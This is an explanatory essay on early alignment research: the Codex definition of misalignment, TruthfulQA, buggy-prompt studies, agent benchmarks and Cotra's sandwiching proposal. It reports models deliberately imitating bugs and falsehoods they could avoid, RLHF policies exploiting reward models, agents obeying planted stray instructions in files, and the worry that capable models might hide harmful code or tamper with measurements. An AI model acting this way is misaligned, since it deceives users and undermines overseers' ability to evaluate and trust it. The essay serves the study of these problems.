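- It is capable of distinguishing situations in which the user wants A from situations in which the user wants B.

By this standard, a model is misaligned only if it could have produced A and could tell which output the user wanted. The first condition excludes lack of ability, such as a small model's failure at long multiplication. The second excludes misunderstanding, such as misreading an ambiguous request.

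The definition does not depend on whether a network has intentions, because the Codex team thought it unclear how far anyone could ascribe intent to such a model. It also gives only sufficient conditions, so a model that nobody has shown to meet them may still be misaligned. The team did not mean the definition to be final, and warned in a footnote that it has "various problems and subtleties".

Just as GPT-3 spelled badly after a misspelled prompt, Codex should follow confused code with confused code and insecure code with insecure code, whether or not it could do better. The team tested this with deliberately planted bugs:

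1. They used 158 problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Each has a description of what a function should do, a reference solution, and tests that check whether a new solution works.
2. For 30 of the problems they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error or a single mistyped character. Code like this usually runs but gives a wrong answer.
3. In front of each new problem they put three solved ones. In one version of the prompt the three solutions were correct, and in another they all had subtle bugs. A third version had no examples.
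4. They also tried adding a comment that told the model to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.
5. They compared how often models of different sizes solved the new problem.

Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Telling it to write correct code helped a little but didn't close the gap. It also did significantly worse with no examples than with correct ones.

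The results after correct examples showed that Codex could write code with fewer bugs. The team partly assumed that it could also tell what the user wanted. The prompt contained an explicit instruction, and they assumed they could easily fine-tune the model to detect such an instruction, but did not report doing so. This assumption seems safe enough for a one-line comment in English, but it would be much less safe for a request that the model had to infer.

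The team considered a lack of robustness the main alternative explanation. The buggy examples might have been so unlike the training data that the model was not capable of writing good code after seeing them. The team thought this was unlikely to be a large factor because GitHub contains plenty of poor code, and they had chosen bugs that should be common there. This argument is plausible but indirect. A stronger test would have added equally unusual but harmless features to the examples and checked that performance did not drop.

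The growing gap is also slightly less alarming than it sounds, because small models solve few problems to begin with. On ordinary HumanEval prompts, the smallest Codex model, with 12 million parameters, solved 2.00% of problems in one attempt, while the largest, with 12 billion, solved 28.81%. If buggy examples halved every model's success rate, the gap would be one percentage point for the smallest model and about 14 for the largest. Still, a growing gap is clearly different from one that disappears as models improve, and the team expected the problem to persist or get worse with more parameters, data and training time.

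They suggested filtering bad code out of the training data, labelling code by quality, and using human feedback. But most people find it very hard to write bug-free code, so those supplying examples or ratings would need help from automated tests, or perhaps from the models themselves. The team worried that a much more capable model trained on user approval could write code that looked good even to a careful reader but did something harmful. They described aligning models that know more than their supervisors as an open problem, which the experiments Cotra had proposed that March were meant to study.

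### Barnes's call for research

Beth Barnes, who had worked on the Codex evaluation, published a call in 2021 for others to do more work of this kind. Barnes hoped to fund some of it and, with William Saunders, a colleague at OpenAI, offered advice to anyone with a serious proposal. Much of the work needed little programming or machine-learning experience. Clear measurements might persuade more machine-learning researchers that misalignment was real and encourage AI companies to compete on how well aligned their products were.

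Barnes thought a model's overall alignment would be hard to measure, but obvious misalignment would be fairly easy to find. One sign is that a model does something it has the knowledge to avoid. For example, it may produce plainly toxic text, give a wrong answer when it should be able to detect its own uncertainty, or get a question wrong although its output in another context shows that it has the knowledge to answer. Another sign is that performance improves significantly after a change that would not help a person, such as rewriting a question as a text to complete or adjusting the randomness of the model's sampling. Such an improvement shows that the model already had the ability.

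This is a useful refinement of the Codex test. Seeing three correct solutions might help a human programmer a little by showing the expected format, but it would hardly help them avoid off-by-one errors in an unrelated problem. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from latent ability.

Since it is hard to find out what a model knows, Barnes also listed abilities that seemed safe to assume, or safe to rule out, for the largest language models of 2021.

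| Probably capable | Probably not capable |
|---|---|
| Keeping to a particular style, genre or subject | Mental arithmetic with more than a few digits |
| Almost perfect English spelling, punctuation and grammar | Conditional logic with more than a few steps |
| Repeating text from the prompt, or avoiding doing so | Keeping track of many characters, properties or conditions |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Knowing about events after the training data |
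| Asking for clarification or admitting ignorance | Knowing obscure facts that appear only a few times online |
| Writing a set number of sentences | Reasoning about physical objects in unusual situations |
| Telling common misconceptions from correct answers to well-known questions | Telling real wisdom from things that merely sound wise |

With such a list, an evaluator can classify many failures without running a separate experiment for each. A spelling mistake from a large model would be evidence of misalignment, but a wrong product of two long numbers would not. The list has to be updated as models improve. Agents based on language models can now repair corrupted Git repositories and recover databases, tasks that take many conditional steps, so an evaluator who still used the right-hand column would blame far too many failures on lack of ability.

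Several of the proposed experiments started from the Codex method. A researcher could put common misconceptions into a trivia prompt and test whether the model answered other questions less accurately than when the prompt contained correct answers. Researchers could also collect a wide range of outputs and count the clearly aligned and clearly misaligned ones, or build tests for specific kinds of misalignment that lacked them. Barnes also suggested interviewing people who used large models about their biggest frustrations, then checking how many of these a model already had the knowledge to fix.

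Some ideas went beyond comparing prompts and looked at a model's probabilities or its internals. If someone could predict which lines of code have bugs from the probabilities a model assigns to them, the model would in some sense often know about the bugs, whatever it wrote. A model might also assign well-calibrated probabilities to its answers, so that answers given a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time, but state badly calibrated percentages when asked. Researchers could also start with knowledge they had located inside a network and measure how often the model made full use of it.

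### What the commenters objected to

One reader asked whether fine-tuning a model on a task and comparing its accuracy before and after would count as measuring misalignment, since there was already plenty of work like that. Barnes said it sometimes would, and gave the example of a model fine-tuned to add three-digit numbers, which requires adding single digits. If the model then gets better at adding single digits, and the fine-tuning was too slight to have taught it anything new, the original model was misaligned, because it had been adding less well than it could. Barnes had no precise criterion for how slight the fine-tuning must be, so whether it revealed an ability or taught one remains a matter of judgment.

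Another commenter found a problem with A and B in the definition. If they are particular outputs, such as two long pieces of code, the model has to be capable of producing exactly that A and of recognising situations in which the user wants exactly that A, which seems too demanding to be useful. If they are properties, such as "working code" and "buggy code", the user prefers working code only when everything else is equal, and may also want code that is short, clear and elegant. A model that falls short on one of these qualities might have struck the best balance it could. To call it misaligned, we would need to know that it could have done better on all the qualities taken together, and that it understood how the user weighs them against each other.

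Barnes had been thinking of A and B as properties and agreed that the definition contained an implicit "all else being equal", but did not expect this to change many conclusions about current models. Ideally, A would be the best answer according to the user and B would be every worse answer, but narrower categories were easier to analyse. Barnes also preferred categories to single cases because a model that guessed at random could appear to know what the user wanted in one case, and an evaluator could pick out the lucky cases.

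The commenter accepted that the Codex result would probably survive the higher standard. This seems right, since users don't want an off-by-one error in exchange for more elegant code. The objection is stronger when a user asks for advice, because a complete answer may be less clear and a frank one may be less kind.

The commenter also doubted that anyone could use the rule that a model is capable of X if it can do some task Y that requires X. Someone who sees only inputs and outputs can know at most that Y requires some computation whose result implies X. A model might work out X together with some other fact A and have no way to separate them. If it could separate them, a suitable prompt or a little fine-tuning should get it to do X directly, and the rule would be unnecessary.

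Barnes replied that the rule did need some assumptions about the model's internals, but that knowing "X and A" might be close enough. Barnes wanted to know whether a model could use its knowledge of X in a plan to outsmart people who don't know X. A model that knows "X and A" could probably work out X with a little thought. Prompts and fine-tuning could also all fail if the part of the model that knows X informs its plans but has no connection to its output. People similarly have subconscious knowledge that they can act on but can't report.

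The commenter found that plausible, but noted that it makes the definition harder to apply. Doing arithmetic internally is different from outputting arithmetic, and the definition counts a model as misaligned only if it could have *output* the better answer. A model that cannot output what it knows is therefore not misaligned by the definition, although it may be exactly the kind of model Barnes was worried about. The objection is a good one, and Barnes's replies did not really answer it. The prompting and fine-tuning test works for ordinary failures, but not for the more dangerous kind of hidden knowledge.

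### TruthfulQA

Barnes named the benchmark TruthfulQA as one of the few examples of such work so far. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) started with two reasons why a language model might say something false. The model may not have learned its training data well enough, as when GPT-3 gave the product of 1,241 and 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643. Or the training objective may reward the false answer because people often write it. Lin, Hilton and Evans called this second kind of error an "imitative falsehood". Larger models should make fewer errors of the first kind and more of the second.

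TruthfulQA contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people would answer falsely. The researchers tested the first batch on the largest GPT-3 model, dropped the questions it consistently got right, and kept 437. They used that experience to write another 380, which they didn't test. Human judges scored whether each answer was truthful and, separately, whether it was informative. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed.

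| | Best model (largest GPT-3, "helpful" prompt) | Human participant |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 58% | 94% |
| Truthful and informative | 21% | 87% |
| False and informative | 42% | 6% |

The human figure comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access. But the differences are so large that a few more participants would hardly have changed the result.

Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while a smaller one answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces. Because Lin and colleagues had selected questions on which GPT-3 failed, they also had to consider whether the phrasing caused the failures. They wrote control questions with the same syntax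 that did not involve misconceptions, and larger models did better on these. This makes odd phrasing an unlikely explanation for the main result.

TruthfulQA shows that imitation can produce falsehoods, but to show misalignment in the Codex sense, we would also need evidence that GPT-3 could have answered correctly. Barnes thought that large models could probably tell common misconceptions from correct answers, but the prompt experiments provide only limited support for this. Changing the prompt made a significant difference to how often GPT-3 was truthful, but not to how often it was both truthful and informative, so the better prompts seem mostly to have made it give more noncommittal answers. GPT-3 could evidently have avoided many of its false statements, which is one of Barnes's signs of obvious misalignment, but the experiment does not show that it could have given correct answers instead.

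Models released soon afterwards, including InstructGPT, scored higher, but still well below humans. The benchmark became standard. *HalluLens* (2025) describes it as one of the most cited tests of factuality and one that often appears in technical papers on new models.

The benchmark's popularity exposed its weaknesses. By 2025, other researchers had found that a small model could do nearly as well as the best models on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. It did this by picking the odd answer out and eliminating paraphrases. The benchmark's creators replaced that version with one that offers one true and one false answer. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models come close to the human baseline on the new version.

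But Namjoo and colleagues also found that surface features of the answers in the new version often reveal which one is true. They built a simple classifier that uses only six such features, including an answer's length, its hedging words and its number of negations. Without the question or any knowledge of the subject, the classifier picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Negation was the most useful feature, which makes sense because the correct answer to a question about a misconception is often that nothing happens. In earlier work that they cite, a small language model fine-tuned on the answers alone reached 83%.

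Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to the problem and released the remaining 476, on which the surface features are almost useless. This does not help if a model has already seen the questions in training, and *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) notes evidence that this has happened. *Safetywashing* (2024) raised the possibility that common truthfulness benchmarks merely track a model's general capability. TruthfulQA was interesting in 2021 because bigger models did worse on it. If scores now rise with general capability, a high score no longer helps to distinguish an honest model from an able one. TruthfulQA is still good evidence about how GPT-3 and its contemporaries behaved, but the usual multiple-choice scores are now little use for comparing leading models.

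### Buggy prompts after Codex

In 2023, Tuan Dinh and colleagues made the Codex experiment more realistic by putting the potential bug in the code that the model had to complete, as happens when a programmer asks for a suggestion halfway through a function. They made one set of problems by changing an operator in HumanEval solutions, and the other from real mistakes in programmers' submissions. A single potential bug cut the test-passing rate of CodeGen-2B-mono, an open code-writing model, by more than half. But this task is also harder for a person, who has to notice the mistake and work around it. It is therefore harder to tell misalignment from lack of ability here than in the original experiment, where the buggy examples were separate from the problem to be solved.

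The prediction that such failures would grow with scale led to a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, for tasks on which larger language models do worse. Ian McKenzie and colleagues described eleven such tasks in 2023. They listed imitation of undesirable patterns in the training data among the likely causes, as the Codex and TruthfulQA papers would suggest. They also found that a model may repeat a memorised phrase instead of following an instruction, do an easier task that resembles the real one, or generalise wrongly from examples that are correct but misleading. Inverse scaling alone is therefore not a sign of imitation. On some tasks, the trend reversed in still larger models.

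In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models repeat particular mistakes. They took 546 known bugs from open-source Java projects, gave seven models the code before each faulty line, and compared each model's next line with the original bug and its later fix. GPT-4's accuracy was 12.27% on the buggy lines and 29.85% on normal code. On average, the models produced about as many buggy completions (149) as correct ones (151). Of the buggy completions, 44.44% were identical to the historical bug, rising to 82.61% for GPT-4o.

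We can't learn much from the drop in accuracy, because programmers also made mistakes at these places, which may just be difficult. The exact copies are more informative because there are many ways to get a line wrong. A model that repeatedly reproduces the original bug has probably learned it from the training data, although some bugs are natural enough that a model could produce them without having seen them. Guo and colleagues did not set out to show that the same model could write the correct line with a better prompt, which the Codex definition would require. Their result is evidence of imitation, but it doesn't show how much ability the imitation conceals.

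### How the distinction has changed

Researchers now routinely check for the robustness problem that worried the Codex team. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) studies models fine-tuned on claims that contradict what they believe, and warns that a damaged model can look misaligned on any evaluation. In its realistic scenarios, one about Brexit and one about Canada's Cannabis Act, the models trained on false claims became misaligned. Their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within about one percentage point of the baseline, so lost knowledge does not explain the change. However, they scored five to eight points lower on following instructions than models trained on true claims. This loss is modest, but it complicates the result, because a model that is worse at following instructions can easily look misaligned.

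Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided errors differently. They asked a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 1 and we measure squared error. A model that always answers 0 has a bias² of 1 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 0 half the time and 1 half the time averages 0.5, so its bias² and variance are both 0.25 and its incoherence is 0.5.

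Hägele and colleagues treated consistent errors as the kind misalignment would produce, and inconsistent ones as more like industrial accidents. The longer models spent reasoning or acting, the more their errors came from variance. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest ones were, if anything, less consistent, although that trend was noisy. They concluded that future systems might be more likely to fail unpredictably than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

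This division does not match the one in the Codex paper. A consistent error may come from ignorance, as when a model has learned a wrong date. A model that answers correctly in half of its attempts has shown that it can produce the right answer, at least if there were too many possible answers for luck to be likely. If it can also tell that the user wants the right answer, its *inconsistent* failures would count as misalignment under the Codex definition. Codex's own bugs might well have differed from one attempt to the next. Measuring consistency helps predict what a failure will look like, but it can't replace a test of what the model was able to do.

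Some recent benchmarks build that test in. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work by typing commands on a computer. They took 89 tasks from an existing benchmark and moved a necessary piece of information from each instruction into a file or message that the agent would naturally come across. They put an irrelevant instruction next to it, such as one to create a marker file.

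They scored an agent on two things. Cue utilisation is how often the agent solves the altered task after seeing the missing information, counting only tasks it had solved with the full instruction. Distraction resistance is how often it does not follow the irrelevant instruction after seeing it. The "task alignment" score is the product of the two. Including only tasks the agent can already solve serves the same purpose as the capability requirement in the Codex definition.

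| Agent's model | Original tasks solved | Cue utilisation | Distraction resistance | Task alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |
| Qwen-3.6 35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were about equally good at the original tasks, but Opus scored three times as high on alignment. In most of the failures, the agent finished the user's task but also carried out a stray instruction.

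*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) reports a similar separation between alignment and ability in agents that must work out which task a user has in mind. On a shopping task that all 14 models could perform almost equally well, their alignment scores differed almost threefold. On two sets of tasks where the models' abilities also differed, 39% of the variation in alignment was independent of ability, though the statistical evidence was borderline for one of the two sets.

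Both benchmarks support the view that alignment needs its own measurements, but they define alignment differently than it was defined in 2021. Mavali and colleagues conclude that their agents are limited mainly by their ability to tell relevant instructions from irrelevant ones, and *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* scores how well models identify what the user wants. In 2021, a model that could not tell what the user wanted counted as incompetent, not misaligned. By that standard, we don't yet know whether GPT-5.5's stray commands show misalignment or incompetence. A tester could find out by showing it the same files and asking which instructions were relevant to the user's task.

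## What did the 2021 proposal ask researchers to do?

In March 2021, four months before OpenAI published the Codex definition, Ajeya Cotra proposed a new line of research on how people could get a model to give a better answer when it was able to. The main example in Cotra's post was health advice.

Someone who feels ill might ask strangers on Reddit or Facebook what to do. GPT-3 had read far more about symptoms and remedies than most of those strangers, and it seemed to Cotra that it could give better advice than they would. Certain prompts produced suggestive evidence of this. By default, though, GPT-3 played what Cotra called "a strange improv game", continuing the prompt as some random internet user might. Cotra asked two questions about the gap between what it could do and what it did:

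1. How can people get GPT-3 to give the best health advice it can, if in some sense they understand less about illness than it does?
2. How can they tell whether it is doing the best it can?

A good doctor could make some progress on the second question just by reading the advice. A patient might be just as pleased with wrong advice if it is clear and polite, so training GPT-3 on patients' ratings would run into the problem Christiano had described.

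Cotra saw this as a small version of a larger problem. People will eventually need to supervise, or have good reason to trust, models more capable than nearly everyone at nearly everything, and Cotra wanted researchers to start practising on the models they had. The claim about GPT-3's medical ability was an intuition, and Cotra reported no measurements to support it.

### Is "narrowly" the right word?

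Cotra called a model "narrowly superhuman" if it had the potential to outdo a large group of people at some task. The group might be users of a programming site or workers on Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs for pay. GPT-3 could therefore be narrowly superhuman at health advice compared with Reddit users, even if every doctor gave better advice.

Abram Demski questioned the word "narrowly" in a comment. He argued that if GPT-3 contained more medical knowledge than the average person has, it presumably also contained more knowledge of mechanics, chemistry, politics and most other subjects people write about. A tool that got good medical advice out of it would probably work for those subjects too. GPT-3 would then be broadly superhuman compared with the average person, but its imitation of people would obscure this.

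Demski wasn't sure that GPT-3 was like this. It might instead have absorbed many true and false statements about medicine, with no way of telling them apart. In that case there would be no hidden expertise to bring out, and the trainers would have to supply the truth themselves. Demski guessed that GPT-3 was somewhere between the two extremes and was curious where.

Cotra agreed that the term "narrowly superhuman" was awkward. Researchers would have people align a model in a domain where it was better than they were. The model would probably also beat those people at many other tasks, but other people would still beat the model at each task, such as doctors at giving medical advice and horror writers at writing horror stories. Cotra had considered "partially superhuman", and wanted to keep the word "superhuman" because the work was meant as practice for aligning models that really would be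 superhuman.

Demski then suggested describing the research as getting models to reveal inaccessible information, in Christiano's sense. Cotra thought this description fit giving advice better than writing stories or solving programming puzzles. Both were satisfied with a looser description, in which researchers look for areas where a model does poorly mainly because it is misaligned rather than because it lacks the capability. Wentworth had drawn the same distinction in July 2020, and the same difficulty applies, since researchers have to guess that a model has an ability before they have managed to bring it out.

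### Why Go does not qualify

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, is superhuman in a much stronger sense than GPT-3. It beats every human player, and it probably makes moves that the best players could not reliably recognise as good. Training it doesn't depend on people recognising good moves, because a simple program can work out who won a game, and with enough training, that signal can bring out the system's full playing strength. Go therefore has no real outer alignment problem, although inner alignment problems might appear at some scale. Cotra wanted cases where both kinds of problem could arise.

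This led Cotra to "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving advice, summarising an article or telling a story, for which no simple program can produce an adequate training signal. The natural approach is to train on examples written by people or on people's ratings. A model that imitates examples learns to do about as well as the people who wrote them. Training on ratings can improve the model further, but only as far as the raters can tell better answers from worse ones. If the model is capable of doing better than that, it isn't obvious how to get it to do so.

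### The formula for a project

Cotra suggested choosing a fuzzy task for which there was some evidence that a leading model could significantly outperform a particular group of people, given the right training signal. A project would then have three parts:

1. **Reward learning.** Find a way for those people to train the model to do the task better than they could, and ideally better than they could even recognise without help. The method should not depend on the researchers' own knowledge of the subject in a way that wouldn't carry over to other subjects.
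2. **Scalability and competitiveness.** Show by argument or experiment that the people would not have to do much more work if the model were 10 or 100 times bigger, or if each piece of work took 10 or 100 times longer to produce or evaluate.
3. **Interpretability and robustness.** Try to understand how the trained model behaves, and remove faults such as lying or going off the rails.

The restriction in the first part rules out many easy improvements. A team working on health advice could write a rule that the model must always tell people with chest pain to see a doctor. The advice would improve, but the team would learn nothing about how to supervise a model that answers questions on economics.

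The second part rules out methods that work only because today's outputs are short. Suppose a person needs ten minutes to check a one-page answer. At that rate, checking a hundred-page report would take more than sixteen hours, and few projects could spend that long on it.

Cotra did not expect this formula to turn out to be the best one. It put outer alignment first, and other projects might reasonably start from inner alignment. The post also gave some rough tests of which projects would count:

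| Test | Cotra's reasoning | What would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an existing large model, preferably one that generates text or music and has well over a billion parameters | The project should start from a skill that the model seems to have and doesn't use | Guessing how large a model the task needs and training it from scratch |
| Do not make the model bigger | The aim is to use existing potential, not to add to it | Training GPT-4 |
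| Involve people, probably through RLHF | If people are unnecessary, the task is probably not fuzzy enough | Most work on self-driving cars, which can use signals such as the distance to other cars |
| Make the model genuinely useful | If the result has little value or interest, the alignment problem was probably too easy | A worthless task chosen because it is convenient |

Whether a project counted was a matter of degree. Cotra summarised the tests as finding a model that researchers had as little idea as possible how to align, and then trying to align it. The usefulness test caused some confusion. Evan Hubinger, commenting on a draft, worried that making a real product involves a lot of engineering that has little to do with alignment. Cotra replied that usefulness was only a sign that researchers had picked a hard enough problem, and that they should skip the engineering. An experiment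 on summarising Reddit posts was about as close to a product as they needed to get.

### The summarising experiment

Cotra knew of no paper that had carried out all three parts of the formula. The summarising experiment in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) came closest. The team chose to work on summaries partly because the usual automatic scores agree poorly with human judgment. They started with about three million Reddit posts that included the writer's own short summary, and kept 123,169 after filtering for quality and for summaries of 24 to 48 tokens.

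The team hired labellers to compare pairs of summaries, and it published 64,832 of these comparisons. It used GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Each model first learned to imitate the Reddit summaries, and then the team trained it further with RLHF. The reward for a summary was

R = r − β log(p_new / p_old)

Here r is the reward model's score, p_new is the probability the model in training gives to the summary, and p_old is the probability the model gave to it before RLHF. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. For example, if training has made a summary 100 times more likely, the logarithm is about 4.6, so the penalty lowers the reward by about 4.6β.

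People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summary to the Reddit writer's 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate Reddit summaries, the figure was 43%. On this task, human feedback helped more than a tenfold increase in size. Some of the improvement came from the models learning to write longer summaries. After controlling for length, Stiennon and colleagues found that people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time.

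The result was a success, but the Reddit writers' summaries were a fairly low standard for comparison. The hired labellers gave the top overall mark on a seven-point scale to 23% of the writers' summaries and 45% of the larger RLHF model's.

The team put much of its work into guiding the labellers. In an earlier project at OpenAI, labellers had liked summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. This time the team gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly told them how they were doing. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

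The team also tested what happens when a model optimises too hard for the reward model's score. Using an earlier reward model, they trained several versions with different values of β. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people liked the summaries less, although the predicted scores stayed high. Eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

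Cotra judged the experiment against each part of the formula:

- On reward learning, it achieved the easier version. The model outdid the people who had written the original summaries, but hardly went beyond what the labellers could evaluate. Cotra gave some credit for the training and quality control, which had produced better judgments than a naive use of ratings would have.
- On scalability, the paper had no explicit argument, but the method was very general and might well work on much harder tasks.
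- On interpretability and robustness, it did not go deep. It did show that too much optimisation led to strange summaries, some of them repetitive or offensive, and it used the penalty to prevent this.

This seems fair, and the paper's figures give some reason for caution about scalability. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%, and collecting the training data had already taken labellers thousands of hours. Stiennon and colleagues were particularly interested in moving to tasks where people can't easily evaluate the outputs, and suggested training AI systems to help with the evaluation. Cotra's next step was a way to test whether such help works.

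### Sandwiching

In a sandwiching experiment, the model's ability at a task lies between those of two groups of people. Researchers try to help the less capable group reproduce the judgments of the more capable one. The steps are roughly these:

1. Experts supply demonstrations and feedback, and the researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on them. Its performance is the target.
2. The researchers set that copy aside and go back to the original model.
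3. Non-experts train the original model with whatever help the researchers can devise.
4. The researchers compare the result with the target.

Cotra gave three examples:

| Task | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions that solve simple coding puzzles | Expert software engineers | People who can't code, or who couldn't solve the puzzles |
| Answering long questions in a field such as economics or physics | Experts in the field | People who know very little about it |
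| Translating between English and French | People fluent in both languages | People fluent in one who barely know the other, or have only a dictionary |

Lample and colleagues had done something similar for translation in 2018, though without human feedback. In the discussion of the draft, Cotra also proposed getting GPT-3 to write a good mystery story with feedback from people who write badly or don't speak the language.

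Researchers running a sandwiching experiment do without expert help, although a company that wanted a good coding model would hire engineers. They do so because no human experts will know more than the models once models are better than all of them. Experts still exist for today's tasks, so they can check whether the non-experts succeeded. Yudkowsky described one form of the problem as making a system that doesn't fool easily fooled people, in a domain where people who are harder to fool can check the answers.

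Cotra expected that the non-experts would need some combination of four aids:

- models trained to help them judge, for example by explaining technical terms or by finding and summarising relevant papers
- ways of breaking a problem into parts and dividing these among many people
- explanations from the model of why it is doing what it does, in simpler terms that connect with things the non-experts understand
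- better training for the non-experts, and better ways to separate their good judgments from mistakes and noise

Suppose a non-expert has to choose between two answers about the effects of a tariff on imported steel. An assistant model could explain the terms and find studies of earlier tariffs. One person could check the arithmetic while another checked whether the studies support the claims. The model that wrote the answers could identify the assumption on which the answers differ. The researchers could also give less weight to people who had misjudged practice questions with known answers.

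Dividing up the work is the most ambitious of these ideas. In a comment, Cotra imagined choosing where to live from hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods. One person could visit them all given a very long time, but many copies of that person could do it faster. Some would each check one feature of one neighbourhood, others would combine the reports on each neighbourhood, and one would make the final choice. This decision is easy to divide because features such as safety and price can be checked separately. People disagreed about whether most hard problems can be divided so neatly.

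Cotra acknowledged that the models of 2021 might be too weak to help people much. In that case, researchers could continue human-feedback experiments like the one on summaries and look for chances to go beyond what the raters could evaluate.

One commenter suggested an easier way to find non-experts: take people who could do the task and give them too little time or withhold some of the facts. Researchers could also skip the experts and test whether people supervise a model better with a tool than without it. The commenter acknowledged that neither shortcut fully captures the problem, because people may one day have to supervise work that depends on concepts they have never developed. Someone short of time can still recognise the right answer when they see it.

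### Measuring the share of the gap closed

Here is how the result of such an experiment might look. All the numbers are invented. A model answers economics questions, and we measure the percentage it gets right after each kind of training:

| Who trained the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Non-experts alone | 60% |
| Non-experts with the new aids | 81% |
| Experts | 90% |

Expert training is worth 30 percentage points more than unaided non-expert training, and the aids recover 21 of them. The share of the gap closed is

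(81 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 21 / 30 = 0.7

A share of 0 means the aids made no difference, and 1 means the non-experts did as well as the experts. The share is negative if the aids made the non-experts do worse.

Cotra's post did not contain this formula. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, defined a version of it for experiments in which a small model takes the place of the non-experts and supplies the training labels for a larger one. They called it "performance gap recovered":

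PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

"Weak" is the small model's own performance, "weak-to-strong" is the large model's performance when trained on the small model's labels, and "strong ceiling" is the large model's performance when trained on correct labels. They noted that their setup resembled sandwiching. The same formula appears in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025).

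Dividing by the gap lets researchers compare tasks of different difficulty, but the share becomes unreliable when the gap is small. Suppose expert training had reached only 63% in the example, and the aids had raised the score from 60% to 62%. The share would be 2/3, almost as good as before. But on a test of 100 questions, the improvement would be only two extra correct answers, which could easily be luck.

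A single percentage also doesn't show which questions the non-experts still got wrong. If most of those errors were persuasive wrong answers, the method would be weakest in the cases that matter most for supervising a more capable model.

### What would count as cheating

Wentworth wrote in a comment that sandwiching is interesting because the experts must take no part in training and contribute no data to it. He predicted that many readers would miss this requirement. Cotra agreed and regretted not emphasising it more as a major goal.

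Suppose the economists in the invented example list the mistakes most beginners make, and the non-experts use the list when they rate answers. The score rises from 81% to 87%, and the share of the gap closed rises from 0.7 to 0.9. But the extra improvement came from the experts. Nobody could write such a list for a subject the model understood better than any person, so we would learn little from the 0.9 about how to supervise that model.

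Expert knowledge can also enter the experiment in less obvious ways. If the researchers gave non-experts the copy of the model that experts trained in the first step, it would pass on what the economists had taught it. Or the researchers might try twenty kinds of aid, score each against the experts' answers and report the best. Those answers would then have determined the method, even though no non-expert had seen them. To avoid this, the researchers could develop the aids on one set of questions, or even one subject, and run the final test on another. Burns and colleagues checked their results against correct answers many times while developing their methods, but held out their largest model and about half of their language tasks.

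It is harder to say what training the non-experts should be allowed. Stiennon and colleagues taught their labellers to agree with the researchers, which was sensible when the aim was good summaries. In a sandwiching experiment, teaching non-experts to agree with experts would defeat the purpose, because the non-experts are supposed to manage without the experts' help. General training in how to compare two arguments would be fine, but many kinds of training fall between these two.

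An experiment can't exclude all expert knowledge. Cotra's suggestions included a dictionary and summaries of relevant papers, which experts presumably wrote. Language models are also trained on a great deal of expert writing before any experiment begins. Burns and colleagues counted this as a limitation of their work, because abilities that people demonstrate in the training data may be easier to elicit than abilities that no person has. Wentworth's rule probably means that experts must not supply judgments or guidance for the experiment, but that anyone can use what they have already published. Even under this reading, a good result would be weaker evidence about models that are ahead of every expert.

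### When no expert is better than the model

Sandwiching needs a group of people who are better than the model, and eventually there may be none. In an appendix, Cotra considered a model that picks stocks better than every human analyst. Cotra started by assuming that methods that had worked in sandwiching would have a good chance of still working. If the same methods had helped people at several levels of ability in several subjects, without using the experts' knowledge, Cotra saw no particular reason for them to fail once a model went from slightly worse than the best people to slightly better. Researchers could then do most of the development while experts could still check it. Yudkowsky thought this step needed great care.

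Cotra also had some ideas for checking a model that was ahead of everyone:

- **Give the aids to both groups.** Train one copy of the model with feedback from top hedge fund analysts and another with feedback from ordinary people, and give both groups the best available help. If the aids work, the expertise of the individuals should matter very little and the two copies should behave alike.
- **Use hindsight.** Compare a model trained on the analysts' feedback with one trained on which stocks actually went up over the following year. It is often easier to recognise a good outcome afterwards than to produce one.
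- **Look inside the model.** Build tools that let professional Go players learn new things about the game by examining AlphaGo Zero. Analysts could later use the same tools to find out whether the stock-picking model was really trying its best.

If the two copies in the first check behave differently, something is wrong with the aids. Agreement is weaker evidence that the aids work, because the model could have misled both groups in the same way. Hindsight avoids this problem as long as people can measure the outcome. Cotra still thought it would be scary to train very capable models entirely on outcomes, because they might eventually tamper with the measurements, as in the example of the diamond in the vault.

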